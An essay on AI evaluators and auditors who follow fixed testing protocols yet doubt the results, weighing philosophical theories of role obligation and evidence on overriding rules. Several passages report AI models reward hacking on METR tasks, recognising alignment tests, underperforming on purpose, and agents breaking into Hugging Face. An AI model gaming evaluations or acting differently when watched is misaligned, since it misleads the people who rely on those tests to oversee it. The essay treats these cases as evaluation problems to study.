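# Dissent by AI auditors and evaluators who must follow a fixed protocol

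## Who judges AI systems, what a protocol fixes, and how doubt arises

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They use the results when deciding whether to train a system further, use it internally or release it. Outside organisations and governments also run tests. Testers usually follow a protocol, meaning the procedure, tests and thresholds fixed before the work begins. Applying the protocol as written produces a finding called the protocol conclusion.

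An evaluator can follow every step of a protocol and still think the resulting finding is wrong. This private doubt becomes dissent once she states it to someone who can act on it, in a report, a file or a formal channel. How much room she has for doubt or dissent depends a good deal on whom she works for and what she signs.

### The people and what they sign

In-house evaluators work for the developer. They build or adopt the tests, run them and write up the results. At OpenAI, this write-up is called the Capabilities Report. Under the company's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the report also includes "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results", so evaluators have at least one place to record doubts. In-house evaluators are responsible for the accuracy of the write-up but not for the release.

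Sign-off officers are the people or committees whose approval or recommendation a developer requires before it trains a model further, uses it or releases it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, signs a recommendation that the chief executive or a delegate can accept or reject.

Third-party evaluators work for organisations outside the developer and publish under their own names. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is covertly working against its developers. Some evaluations need the developer's help and others do not. The list of evaluations accompanying METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes the June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a partnership, and a June 2025 report on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that had no company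 involvement. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes checking a developer's own evaluation from testing the model by independent methods and from lending the developer expertise it lacks. An expert in the third role builds tests for the company's internal use and may have no report of her own in which to disagree.

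Government institutes test models to inform the state. Ten of them, or their governments, belong to a network founded in November 2024 that writes shared guidance on testing methods. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute judged early on that the science was too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. It vouches instead for its findings about what a model can do and where its protections fail.

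An auditor checks a developer's claims or conduct against stated criteria and reports the result. METR comes close to this role when it reviews a company's own risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judges the argument in a report that the developer Anthropic issued in February 2026. The reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's first arrangements with developers were much looser. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a passage in which METR called them pilots of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures".

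The newest role is the embedded assessor, a third-party evaluator who works inside the developer with access to internal material. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. A month later, OpenAI named four organisations in this role in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

METR now has three of these roles, so its employees' duties depend mostly on which engagement they are working on.

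### From a score to a decision

Four steps connect a test to a release: a score, an indicator, a threshold determination and a decision. A hypothetical biology test illustrates how much they differ.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help a person with little training do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Biologists write 240 questions about why a procedure has failed and how to fix it. The evaluators use 180 of them to find out how best to prompt the model, and set aside the other 60 for the test. Under the protocol, the model gets five attempts at each of the 60 questions, and a written marking guide determines which answers are right. The score is the share of all 300 answers that are right, and a score of 70 per cent or more indicates possible danger. The model gets 195 answers right, or 65 per cent, which is below that threshold.

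Everything so far was fixed in advance, and anyone careful could check it against the files. The next step is to interpret the score. OpenAI calls a pre-set score like the 70 per cent an "indicative threshold", a level of performance suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The capability threshold itself is defined in words. For biology and chemistry at the level OpenAI labels High, it is whether the model can give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A count of right answers doesn't measure this directly, so someone has to judge how well it indicates that the model has reached the threshold.

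Under OpenAI's framework, this determination draws on the indicative results but "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how robust the tests were. The Safety Advisory Group can find the threshold crossed, find it not crossed, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean expert probing of the model or a study in a real laboratory. A committee would have reason to ask for one in the invented case. With only sixty questions, the 95 per cent margin of error on the score is about 5 to 12 points either way, depending on how far the five attempts at a question tend to succeed or fail together, and the 70 per cent line may well lie inside it. The company's leadership then decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

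A real case from 2026 was similar. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in the framework, for cyberattack. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and it said in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model met the threshold. An evaluator who thought the August wording too weak, or the September wording too strong, would have been disagreeing with a judgement.

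Some evaluators would like less of the chain to depend on judgment. The AI Security Institute set a long-term goal of defining in advance which results would count as above each threshold. OpenAI's chain may also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

### Why anyone fixes a protocol in advance

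The most obvious reason to fix a protocol is to make results comparable. METR estimates a "time horizon" for each model, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR uses a shared set of tasks, one scoring method and a small stock of supporting software across the models it reports together. When it enlarged the task set and changed the software, it reran models with the new setup. Without this consistency, a higher score might reflect an easier test rather than a better model. How much to hold constant depends on the question. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, asks evaluators always to mark answers by the same criteria, but it lets prompts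 differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do at its best.

Fixing the protocol also stops people from choosing the test after they have seen the result. In the example of the 300 answers, counting a question as solved whenever any one of the five attempts succeeded might yield 85 per cent from the same transcripts, well over the threshold. Both ways of counting are defensible, the second because a determined novice can ask five times, but an evaluator who picks between them after seeing both totals is no longer measuring anything. Preregistration, which the network counts as best practice, prevents this by requiring evaluators to write, review and approve the experiments and draft reports before they start work on the model. The locked questions serve a related purpose. Evaluators who adjust prompts on the same items they later report will tend to overstate what the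 model can do, and the network ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

Financial interests can also bias an evaluation. A company that has announced a launch has reasons to find a borderline score reassuring, and the people marking the answers may own its shares. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, but its in-house staff cannot be independent in that way. Deadlines add to the pressure. The AI Security Institute named rigorous testing on tight timelines, particularly before release, as a key challenge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, though no court has yet upheld the claim. If a protocol sets its threshold months earlier, before anyone knows which model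 will score near it, the evaluator can cite it when pressed, and anyone who wants it moved in launch week has to ask openly. The fixed threshold also restrains an evaluator who dislikes a model and would welcome a reason to hold it back.

But a fixed protocol also preserves any mistakes made in writing it. OpenAI's playbook warns that a standard harness, the software through which a model uses tools and keeps track of its work, can understate what the model is able to do. It cites a cyberattack exercise by the AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with results still rising at the largest budget tried. If a protocol had fixed the smaller budget, evaluators who followed it exactly could have greatly understated the model's abilities.

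### Four kinds of doubt

Sometimes the evaluator suspects that the team did not follow the protocol. In the biology test, a colleague may have used a dozen of the locked questions while adjusting the prompts. This can happen without anyone cheating. The Frontier Model Forum observes that errors in the original testing are often found only when outsiders repeat the documented steps. The network warns that a provider may serve a faulty or cut-down version of a model without the evaluators noticing, so that they test the wrong version.

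A second worry is that the team followed the protocol, but the protocol does not measure the danger. The biology questions might reward textbook knowledge when novices fail at the hands-on work. The Forum gives a similar example, a test of knowledge about pathogens that may measure only general knowledge of microbiology. A test can also miss the danger because it comes too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in the argument, since it was by then seeking to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing holds regardless.

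Or the threshold may be in the wrong place. Perhaps trained biologists score 70 per cent, while a model scoring 50 would give a novice all the help he needed. Without a human baseline, as the network notes, evaluators can't tell from a percentage whether a performance is strong or poor.

The remaining doubt is about the wording of the final summary. An evaluator may accept every number and still object to the statement that the model "cannot" help a novice, when the evidence is 65 per cent on sixty questions with one set of prompts. The Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws that reviewers find, and the AI Security Institute advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

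These doubts can make a result seem either too alarming or too reassuring. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the raw results implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the marking, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator who saw only the first figure would have been right to think it too alarming. Other faults lower scores, as when a model refuses the questions or deliberately underperforms because it has recognised a test.

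The same results can support both a protocol's conclusion and an evaluator's doubt about it. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of those samples, its reasoning records showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison versions. A reader can be reassured by the answers and still wonder how the model would behave unwatched. Such cases are likely to become more common. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reported that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

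### Breaking a rule and disagreeing with a result

These doubts do not all belong in the same reporting channel. A noncompliance report is a complaint that somebody broke a policy, but dissent may concern a result that everyone reached by following the rules exactly.

If a colleague used the locked questions, an investigator can establish this from the logs, and the fairly clear remedy is to discard the score and test again. If the questions were poor, the threshold badly placed or the summary too confident, an investigator who asks only whether anyone broke the protocol will find every step complete and close the file without addressing the evaluator's concern.

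Under OpenAI's framework, for example, any employee may raise concerns about potential violations of the policy "or about its implementation", which might cover a badly chosen test. But OpenAI promises to track and investigate only potential noncompliance, and to take corrective action where it substantiates a report. It makes no such promise to an employee who accepts that her colleagues followed the policy but thinks the result is wrong.

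People can follow a protocol and still reach a wrong result, whether it fixes a step or leaves that step to a committee's discretion. But the protocol's wording affects which errors count as breaches. If it requires evaluators to check for reward hacking, skipping the check is a breach that anyone can report, rather than a matter of disagreement about validity.

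## Why a role can oblige someone to report a conclusion they doubt

In the hypothetical biology test, the model got 195 of 300 answers right, which is 65 per cent and below the line of 70 per cent. Suppose the evaluator who ran the test then reads the wrong answers and finds 20 in which the model correctly named the fault in the laboratory procedure but proposed a repair that the marking guide doesn't list. She thinks most of these repairs would work. Counting those 20 answers as right would raise the score to almost 72 per cent. She and her colleagues followed every step of the protocol, but she now thinks the test is too weak to detect the help this model can give, and the report she is due to sign places the model below the line.

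Few people would want her to type in 72 per cent, but it is not obvious why she should sign for a result she thinks is misleading. Philosophers have long argued about such conflicts, but usually with judges, soldiers and lawyers as their examples, so applying their arguments to AI evaluation takes some extrapolation.

### Judging a case and judging the rule

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, defended utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is producing the most good overall. Critics had complained that it would let officials punish an innocent man, or anyone break a promise, whenever the results were better on the whole. Rawls replied that they had confused the reasons for having a practice with the reasons for an act within it. If a boy asks why people put other people in jail, his father can talk about protecting the public. If he asks why J went to jail yesterday, the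 answer is that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. Legislators have to consider the public good when they write the criminal law, while a judge has to determine whether J broke it.

The reply depends on a distinction between two kinds of rules. Some rules only summarise past decisions, and anyone may set them aside when a case looks unusual. Others define a practice, and the acts they govern do not exist without them. For example, a person can swing a bat alone in a field but can strike out only in a game of baseball. A batter who asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time would seem to be joking. He may believe that baseball would be better with four strikes, but when he argues for the change he is acting as a reformer, not as a batter. Rawls thought of promises in the same way. The point of making one is to give up the freedom to reconsider the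 case later, so that other people can plan.

A score under a protocol is defined by rules, as a strikeout is in baseball, so "65 per cent" means nothing without the questions, the five attempts and the marking guide. The evaluator can argue that the guide is bad, but she is then proposing a different protocol and should say so. When she and her colleagues fixed the guide in advance, they also gave up the freedom to reopen it, much as people do when they make a promise.

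Rawls also explained what goes wrong when officials secretly keep that kind of freedom. In his imagined institution of "telishment", senior officials may frame an innocent man if they think it would stop a crime wave. Nobody could easily check them, and citizens would never know whether a convicted man had been punished or telished. A company whose evaluators could quietly adjust scores for the public good would have the same problem. A reader who saw a score of 65 per cent could not tell whether it had been adjusted, and the evaluators could also adjust scores in launch week, when the pressure is to move them in the other direction.

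The argument is most open to challenge where it assumes that a given rule defines a practice. Rawls expected many borderline cases and thought that practices define relatively few of the acts in moral life. The marking guide fits his account well, but the 70 per cent line is only indicative, which makes it closer to a rule of thumb. Whether the model can help a novice make a weapon does not depend on any protocol, so the account does not fit that question. The argument therefore obliges the evaluator to report the 65 per cent, but not to assert anything about novices that she doubts.

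### Reasons that a role shuts out

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain how a rule can bind someone who has good arguments against following it. He did so with the idea of an exclusionary reason, which he called his "central new idea concerning practical reason" (quoted in Moore, *Requiem for a Concept*). *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell, 2025) retells Raz's main example, in which an officer orders a soldier, Jeremy, to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy weighty reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits that his friend may be right, but thinks it is not a subordinate's place to decide what is best.

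In Raz's analysis, most reasons count for or against an act, and people weigh them against each other. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however heavy they are. The order gives Jeremy an exclusionary reason, so he should not act on his friend's arguments, even though nothing has outweighed them. But the order does not exclude every reason. If the officer ordered Jeremy to torture the van's owner, he should refuse, because a military order does not exclude the reasons against torture.

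On this account, the evaluator's agreement to work under the protocol gives her a reason not to act on her own view of the 20 answers when she calculates the score. Raz thought an authority's directives could bind people who would do better by following them than by relying on their own judgement. She may be such a person, because she marked the answers a second time after seeing a total that worried her, and the worry could have made her too generous. But the account rules out only acting on a reason, not thinking about it, so she can still believe that the guide is wrong and say so.

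Several philosophers deny that exclusion adds anything. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* concludes that people deciding whether to comply with a binding instruction never need to treat it as exclusionary. The protocol could instead be a very weighty reason, because other people rely on it, that an evaluator weighs against her doubt like any other reason. A grave enough doubt could then outweigh the protocol, whereas if the protocol excludes some reasons, she has to ask whether her doubt is one of them. Raz's theory does not settle whether the risk of helping someone make a weapon is an excluded reason, as in the van case, or one that still counts, as in the torture case. She would have to decide that using the very judgement that exclusion was meant to replace.

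Russell keeps Raz's idea and builds a general account of roles on it, the filtering model, in which a role excludes some reasons and lets others through. He contrasts this with a balancing model, in which a role only adds reasons to be weighed with the others, and a shielding model, in which the role's own code replaces all other considerations.

Russell's clearest case is Linda Keen, president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. In November 2007 she kept a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, closed because its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The reactor was one of a handful in the world that produced medical isotopes, and hospitals began to run short. Ministers pressed her to let it reopen. She put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards tolerate, and held that the commission had no authority to take isotopes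 into account. Parliament then passed emergency legislation allowing the reactor to restart from 16 December, and the government later removed her as president. Russell assumes for the sake of argument that reopening was the better choice overall, but he still thinks Keen acted rightly, because it was up to elected representatives to weigh safety against the supply of isotopes.

Keen could leave the weighing to Parliament because Parliament already knew about the isotopes. Russell allows that he might judge the case differently if legislators had been unable to react quickly. In the biology case, only the evaluator has read the 20 answers with this question in mind. If she leaves them out, the committee that is supposed to weigh the evidence cannot consider them. The division of labour that requires her to leave the marking alone therefore also gives her a strong reason to report what she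 found.

Russell also separates what a role requires from what it permits. His example is the tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*, whose job lets him distract audiences from the harm of smoking but leaves him to decide how. Because he could do the job differently, he can't answer every criticism by saying he was doing his job. An evaluator is in a similar position if her report has space for observations, as OpenAI's Capabilities Report does, and she chooses to leave it blank.

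### Rules that accept some wrong answers

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave a less flattering defence of following rules. His *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) and his book *Playing by the Rules* treat a rule as a generalisation that people have agreed to stop reopening. Generalisations fit their purpose imperfectly. DeCew's review of the book gives two examples: driving above 55 miles an hour is not hazardous on every drive, and a drinking age of 21 does nothing about older people who cannot drink responsibly. A generalisation becomes "entrenched" when people follow it even in the cases it fits badly, and only then does it work as a rule.

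Anyone who follows an entrenched rule will sometimes reach a worse answer than a perfect judge would. Schauer accepted this, and on his view rules mainly allocate the power to decide. The designers of a system have to compare the errors people will make by following the rule with the errors the same people would make by deciding each case themselves. When those people are rushed, biased or inexpert, the rule may well do better.

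The 70 per cent line will sometimes clear a model that can help a novice and sometimes flag one that can't, and the people who set it presumably knew that. So an apparent exception does not show that the rule is bad. The evaluator's confidence does not count for much either, because an evaluator with poor judgement would feel just as confident.

This is a good argument for the people who write protocols, but it is less persuasive to the person who has to follow one. Schauer called this the asymmetry of authority. Designers can reasonably demand obedience in every case, even though someone who really has found an exception can reasonably disobey. Even if most people in her position are mistaken, it doesn't follow that she is. How often people who override a rule are right is an empirical question. Schauer's own solution for legal systems was to give rules presumptive force, so that they hold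 unless the reasons against them are especially strong. But someone still has to decide when a reason is strong enough, and if the evaluator decides alone, she recovers much of the discretion that the rule took away.

### Duties that come with the job

Michael Hardimon's *Role Obligations* (1994) defines a role obligation as a moral requirement attached to an institutional role, such as citizen, sister or bus driver. The role's function determines what the requirement is, and the requirement's force comes from the role itself. On what Hardimon called the standard view, people acquire the duties of a job by signing on for it, much as they would by making a promise. He thought this view distorted the matter, because people who take their work seriously identify with it and treat its norms as reasons of their own. An evaluator of this kind reports the 65 per cent because that is what an evaluator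 does, and may never think about her contract.

It is hard to defend the claim that a role creates obligations by itself, since plenty of roles are corrupt or pointless. Simmons (1996), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, answered that the standard view, on which the obligations come from outside the role, is standard because it is true. If Simmons is right, the evaluator owes what she agreed to do. We can easily infer from her taking the job that she agreed to follow a marking guide, but not that she agreed to let readers be misled, and it's doubtful that agreeing to that would bind her anyway.

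Under Hardimon's definition, the evaluator's duty also depends on what her function is. If it is to run a protocol accurately, she has done her duty once she reports 65 per cent. If it is to inform the people who decide about a model's dangers, she must also tell them about the 20 answers. OpenAI's request for observations that should affect interpretation fits the second description better. On that reading, she should speak as a matter of both conscience and role, so Hardimon's account requires dissent here, although it looks like an argument for conformity.

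### What a role cannot make permissible

Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, is suspicious of all such arguments. He writes about people whose work involves harming or deceiving others on someone's behalf, such as trial lawyers, campaign strategists and lobbyists. His extended example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI for years, then served the Revolution and executed the king. Sanson's possible defences closely resemble those that modern professionals give. Applbaum concludes that institutions and their roles ordinarily cannot make it morally permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong.

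Applbaum argues that a good system doesn't automatically justify what each participant does. He is replying to defenders of adversary professions, who often say that a system works well when each person in it sticks to a narrow task. It may be good for a society to contain many conflicting beliefs, but this gives no one a reason to adopt a false belief, and it doesn't justify spreading information one believes to be false. Similarly, it may be good for AI developers to use fixed protocols, but an evaluator may still do wrong by passing on a conclusion she thinks is false.

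Applbaum also argues that people can't escape judgment by renaming what they do. A lawyer who deliberately makes a jury believe something she knows to be untrue may call this zealous advocacy, but it is still deception, and people can judge her for it. She also can't say that the role did it and she did not, an excuse Applbaum calls the "no-hands solution". An evaluator who answers every complaint by saying that the report gives the institution's finding, not hers, is using a version of that excuse.

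Russell objects that if people in roles face all the reasons that anyone else faces, Keen should have weighed the isotopes, and independent regulators would lose much of their value. That objection seems right about Keen, but it is a weaker defense of an evaluator who signs a misleading summary, because Keen deceived nobody and openly applied a standard that everyone could see.

For the same reason, Applbaum's case against adversaries doesn't apply to much of an evaluator's work. She needs no special permission from her role to say "the model got 195 of 300 answers right under this marking guide", because it is true and she would be free to say it in any job. She needs permission only for statements that would be dishonest without it, and Applbaum holds that a role ordinarily can't give that permission.

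### Whether a signature states a belief

Whether a statement is dishonest depends partly on what the signer has put forward as her own view. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes believing something from accepting it. Believing something, in Cohen's account, means being disposed to feel that it is true, which people can't do at will. Accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not one feels it to be true, which people can choose to do. A lawyer may accept for professional purposes that her client is innocent without believing it.

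An employer can oblige the evaluator to accept the protocol's conclusion as a premise for the next step, for example by listing the model as below the indicative threshold and sending the file to the committee under that heading. It can't oblige her to believe that the test worked, because she can't believe something on command. This distinction removes the apparent paradox of a duty to reach a conclusion one doubts. It does not show that she may assert the conclusion to people outside the process, who might reasonably take it for her opinion. A jury understands a defence lawyer's role, but a journalist who reads an evaluation report may know much less about what its signatures mean.

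Jennifer Lackey, in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), argued that people can properly assert what they do not believe. Her best-known example is Stella, a schoolteacher whose religious faith makes her a creationist. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, so she teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from an earlier species. Lackey calls an assertion selfless when the speaker lacks the belief for reasons unrelated to evidence, sees that the evidence strongly supports the claim, and asserts it for that reason.

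An evaluator who has only a bad feeling about a model is like Stella. She can sign with a clear conscience if the evidence for the report's summary is strong and her unease has no basis in it. The evaluator in the biology case does not meet Lackey's conditions, because her doubt comes from 20 answers that she has read and can show to a colleague. Lackey's example therefore justifies signing in far fewer cases than it might seem to. Some would also dispute Stella's case, because her pupils assume she is speaking sincerely and would feel misled if they learned what she believes.

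A signed report can contain both the signer's own beliefs and the institution's findings. The signer should believe the report's description of what the team did, because that is her testimony. She can report that the score falls below the protocol's threshold whatever she thinks of the threshold, because anyone can check that finding against the rules. A summary that the model "does not give novices meaningful help" is a claim about the world, and most readers will assume that the people who signed it think it is true. If the company wants her signature to mean only that the team ran the test correctly, the report can say so next to her name. Otherwise, most readers will still assume she believes the summary, even if the company calls it an institutional finding.

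### What accountants may not put their names to

Accountants regularly sign statements that other people have prepared, so they have had to turn these distinctions into rules. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an international code of ethics that professional bodies adopt or use as a model. According to IESBA's *Now Available* (2025), the current edition was released on 7 October 2025, with revisions on using outside experts and on sustainability reporting due to take effect in December 2026.

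The central rule is paragraph R111.2 of IESBA's *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025). An accountant "shall not knowingly be associated with" a report or other information that she believes contains a materially false or misleading statement, or statements made recklessly. The rule also covers information that misleads by omitting or obscuring something required. If she later discovers that she is associated with such information, she must take steps to end the association.

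The IESBA rule depends on what the accountant believes, so she can't defend herself by showing that everyone followed the procedure. She must believe that the statement is misleading, not just have a vague worry, and the statement must be material. She can stay involved with a flawed document without breaking the rule if she issues a modified report that does not hide the flaw, for instance one that states an exception.

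Another paragraph, R113.3, requires accountants, where appropriate, to tell users about the inherent limitations of their work and explain the implications. An evaluator with a similar duty could hardly stay silent about a marking guide that rejects repairs she thinks would work. The Code also allows that following it will not always serve the public interest. In unusual cases where compliance seems to lead to a disproportionate outcome, it encourages the accountant to consult a professional or regulatory body, but does not give her general permission to break the rule on her own.

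This Code gives these duties to accountants and none to AI evaluators. The principle still transfers fairly easily, because it concerns signatures and the people who rely on them. The appeal to an outside body transfers less easily, because an accountant can usually name the body she would consult, while an AI evaluator may have no equivalent that is entitled to see the material.

### Four responses to the doubted score

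The evaluator can sign without comment, sign and state her reservation, refuse to sign, or change the result. The table applies each theory to her case, assuming the report includes the sentence about meaningful help to novices.

| | Sign silently | Sign with a stated reservation | Refuse to sign | Alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Permitted for the score, not clearly for the claim about novices | Permitted, if she marks it as criticism of the protocol | Permitted if the practice allows it, or by leaving the office | Excluded |
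| Raz | Permitted if her doubt is among the excluded reasons | Permitted | Only for reasons that the role does not exclude | Excluded |
| Schauer | Presumptively permitted | Permitted | If her reasons are strong enough to rebut the presumption | Excluded |
| Hardimon | Only if her function is limited to running the test | Permitted, and probably required | If signing would defeat the function of her role | Excluded |
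| Applbaum | Not if it would mislead readers | Permitted | Permitted | Excluded while an honest course is open |

The theories differ most on whether she may sign without comment. There is a reasonable case for doing so when the report contains only the score and the method, and its readers know that a committee will interpret them. The case is weaker when the report also describes what novices can do. Under the accountants' rule, whether she may sign would then depend on whether she believes that claim is materially misleading. If she only thinks the marking guide might be too strict, she could perhaps sign. In the case described, her doubts go further than that, so she ought not to sign without comment.

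A stated reservation fits all five theories. She reports 65 per cent as the protocol conclusion and adds that 20 answers failed only because the marking guide did not list the repair, and that she thinks most of those repairs would work. To be honest about the reservation, she should also say that she noticed the pattern after seeing the total and that no second biologist has checked it. If she mentions the 72 per cent, she should make clear that it comes from her own re-marking and counts all 20 answers as right, including any repairs she isn't sure about. The committee can then ask for an independent marking, reject her view, or decide that the point is too small to matter.

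Refusing to sign makes most sense when the company will not let her state the reservation, or when the summary is so misleading that a note would not correct it. IESBA treats withdrawal similarly. An accountant caught between conflicting principles may consult others inside or outside the organisation, but must still resolve the conflict herself or, if necessary and lawful, disassociate from the matter. People who admire refusal tend to overlook that it can leave the committee less informed. If a colleague signs in her place, the report may go out with no mention of the 20 answers, and the committee will know less than if she had signed with a reservation. If she refuses, she should give the committee her reasons. Telling anyone outside the company raises separate duties of confidentiality.

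Altering the result means marking the 20 answers as right and reporting 72 per cent as the protocol score. Even if she is correct about every answer, the report would be false, because the answers were not marked that way under the guide. Rawls would object that she is changing the rules while claiming to apply them. Raz would say that she is acting on the judgement the protocol excluded. Schauer would object that she has made a decision the rule gave to someone else, and Hardimon that an evaluator who invents results cannot perform any plausible version of her function. Applbaum could object without a theory of roles, since it is wrong for anyone to deceive people who rely on a report.

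A colleague with the opposite worry could do the same thing. He sees a score of 72 per cent, decides that 20 of the right answers were lucky guesses, drops those questions and reports 65. His reasons might be as good as hers. An organisation that allowed either change could not consistently forbid the other, and nobody reading the final number would know which change had been made.

The hardest objection is that a false number might seem justified if she were sure that the model would help someone kill thousands of people. Rawls accepts that a practice can excuse people when the consequences of keeping to it would be extremely severe, Raz's exclusions have limits, and Applbaum counts deception as a possible strategy of official dissent in some conditions. None of them rules out a lie in every imaginable emergency. But severe stakes are a reason to make the danger known and, if necessary,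 to refuse to cooperate, and she can do both while telling the truth. A committee that hears about the 20 answers has a better reason to hold the model back than one that receives an unexplained 72 per cent. If someone later checks the files and finds that she made the number up, the company will have an easy excuse to ignore what she was right about.

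## When a private doubt should change the outcome

Suppose the evaluator in the biology test signs with her reservation. The committee then has a score below the threshold and her note about the 20 rejected answers. Her note is pointless unless some doubts can hold a model back, but if every doubt could, the threshold would hardly matter. Since the 1950s, psychologists and later economists have measured what happens when people depart from a rule because they think they know better. In most of the settings they studied, people did worse than the rule would have.

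### Experts against formulas

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using a person's file to make a forecast, such as whether a prisoner on parole will offend again. In the clinical method, an expert reads the file and makes a judgment, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In the statistical method, somebody puts the facts into an equation or looks them up in a table of past cases. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing the two, and in all but one the statistical method did as well or better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, later reviewed 136 studies from many fields and found the statistical method almost always equal or superior.

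In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled those studies and found the statistical methods about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a later preface to his book, which Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes, that clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5 per cent of studies. In many of the others, the two did about equally well. The formula's advantage is therefore modest but very consistent.

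Gordon Allport, a leading psychologist of personality, was right that a frequency in a group is not a fact about one member. Meehl's book quotes him objecting to the inference that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, then this delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. An evaluator makes much the same complaint when she says that a new model is unlike the models people had in mind when they set the threshold. But anyone who rejects the 80 per cent figure has to use some other figure, and the studies compared how well those other figures did.

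The comparison between clinicians and fixed rules concerns how each uses the same data. An evaluator who looks at the scores the protocol uses and feels that they add up to something worse is in the clinician's position, and the evidence favors the protocol over her judgment. The comparison is less relevant to an evaluator who has found a fact the protocol never collected.

### The professor with the broken leg

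Meehl accepted that a forecaster should sometimes abandon the formula. In his example, a sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema, and it gives a probability of 0.9 that Professor X will go tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible sociologist would then abandon the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the cases he used to build it.

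The sociologist doesn't need data on broken legs and cinemas, because he knows that people with broken legs don't go out much. Anyone can confirm the broken leg with the doctor, and it clearly makes a trip to the cinema much less likely. The case for overriding the equation would be much weaker if the doctor had said only that the professor sounded tired on the telephone. The original cases presumably included plenty of tired people, and nobody knows how much tiredness should lower the estimate of 0.9.

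Few people object to making an exception when a decisive fact, such as a broken leg, makes a rule's prediction clearly wrong. The dispute is over how many of the exceptions people make are based on facts this decisive.

### People who overrode a test or an algorithm

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same low-skilled service job, something like data entry or call-centre work. The median worker left after 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and recruiters saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The test was useful, since workers hired after a location adopted it stayed about 25 per cent longer.

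The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. On average, recruiters made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. If they had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, the recruiters who made the most should have hired the best workers. Instead, across 445 managers, workers' stays were 6 to 7 per cent shorter where the exception rate was one standard deviation higher. The researchers also compared red applicants hired as exceptions with green and yellow applicants from the same pool whom recruiters passed over and hired in a later month. The greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than the reds, and the yellows 12 per cent longer.

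Hoffman and colleagues had no record of job offers, so some of the exceptions may have been made because every green applicant had turned the job down. The result held, though, when they looked only at pools with plenty of green applicants. They also warn that private impressions may be more useful in skilled work, citing Li and Agha's finding that scientific reviewers' judgements of proposals carried information that CVs and other measures lacked. Evaluating an AI system is probably closer to reviewing science than to staffing a call centre.

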